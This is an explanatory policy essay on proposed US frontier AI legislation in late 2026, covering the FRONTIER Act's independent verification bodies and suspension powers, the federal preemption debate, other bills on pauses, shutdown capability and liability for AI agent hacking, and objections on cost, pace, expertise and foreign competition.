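Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and the new Congress sits from January. The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Under the bill, licensed "independent verification organizations" would continually assess the largest developers, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. These bodies would judge whether a developer's framework adequately reduces catastrophic risks. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, they could therefore have asked both whether OpenAI had followed its rule and whether the rule was good enough.

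The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026) says that the developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic had none of these protections when the government suspended Fable 5 in June. The bill would also bar the government from using any other federal power on the same grounds, which would presumably rule out another improvised export order for that purpose. Violations, such as defying a suspension order, would carry penalties of up to $10 million each per day.

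Most of the argument in Congress is about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding duties for AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In a statement from Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Peters praised its uniform standards as better than a "fifty-state patchwork". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan instead proposed a federal floor, which would let states keep stronger laws. Obernolte had not signed on to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A floor would let Illinois keep its compulsory evaluations if they were stricter than the federal ones.

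Other bills go further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes one by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Ted Lieu plans to push a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. Bills by Josh Hawley, Chris Murphy and Lori Trahan would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents. These lawsuits would help after the kind of attack that the FRONTIER Act's assessments are meant to prevent.

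None of these bills is likely to become law soon. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those majorities are short of the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate and the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto. Fiefia and Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, doubted in December that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

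### Objections to legal rules

Schruers argues that different state rules raise costs, especially for small companies. His association estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster use of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, not just those on frontier models. The frontier laws resemble one another and mostly exempt small companies, so a large lab can often comply with all of them by meeting the strictest. One good federal standard would still be cheaper than several state ones, which is a reason to pass it before removing the state laws.

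Laws also change more slowly than AI models. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect about 18 months later. OpenAI went from its first model with "high" cyber ability to its first "critical" one in seven months. Dean Ball, whose view Gallagher discusses, thinks SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength for this reason. A legislature can set the duty itself and let a specialist body update the tests. The pace of AI development is also an argument against freezing state laws while Congress waits. Fiefia said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" in response to a proposed freeze of that length.

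States may lack the experts to judge a frontier model, and Butler has questioned whether even federal agencies have enough of them. A state needs little technical knowledge to check whether a lab published its framework or reported an incident within 15 days, but it needs outside evaluators or help from a body such as CAISI to judge whether the lab's safeguards would stop a skilled attacker. The lack of federal expertise is a poor reason to stop states from regulating altogether. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that Fiefia's bill on safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill died in the state Senate. The administration has also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency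 Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

Foreign competition is the hardest objection to answer. An American law may slow American labs while doing little about a Chinese company that publishes its weights. But most of the duties in these laws should cause little delay, because writing a framework and reporting incidents take little time compared with training a model. Nearly all the frameworks CSIS compared also require security against theft, which protects a lab's lead over foreign rivals as well as the public.

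The power to stop a release could do more harm. Suspending an American model would mainly deprive defenders of a useful tool if a foreign lab has already published an equally dangerous one. But if the American lab is several months ahead, a short suspension could give defenders time to repair their systems. Before issuing an order, officials would therefore need to compare the model with what people can already download, and publish as much of that comparison as they safely could.
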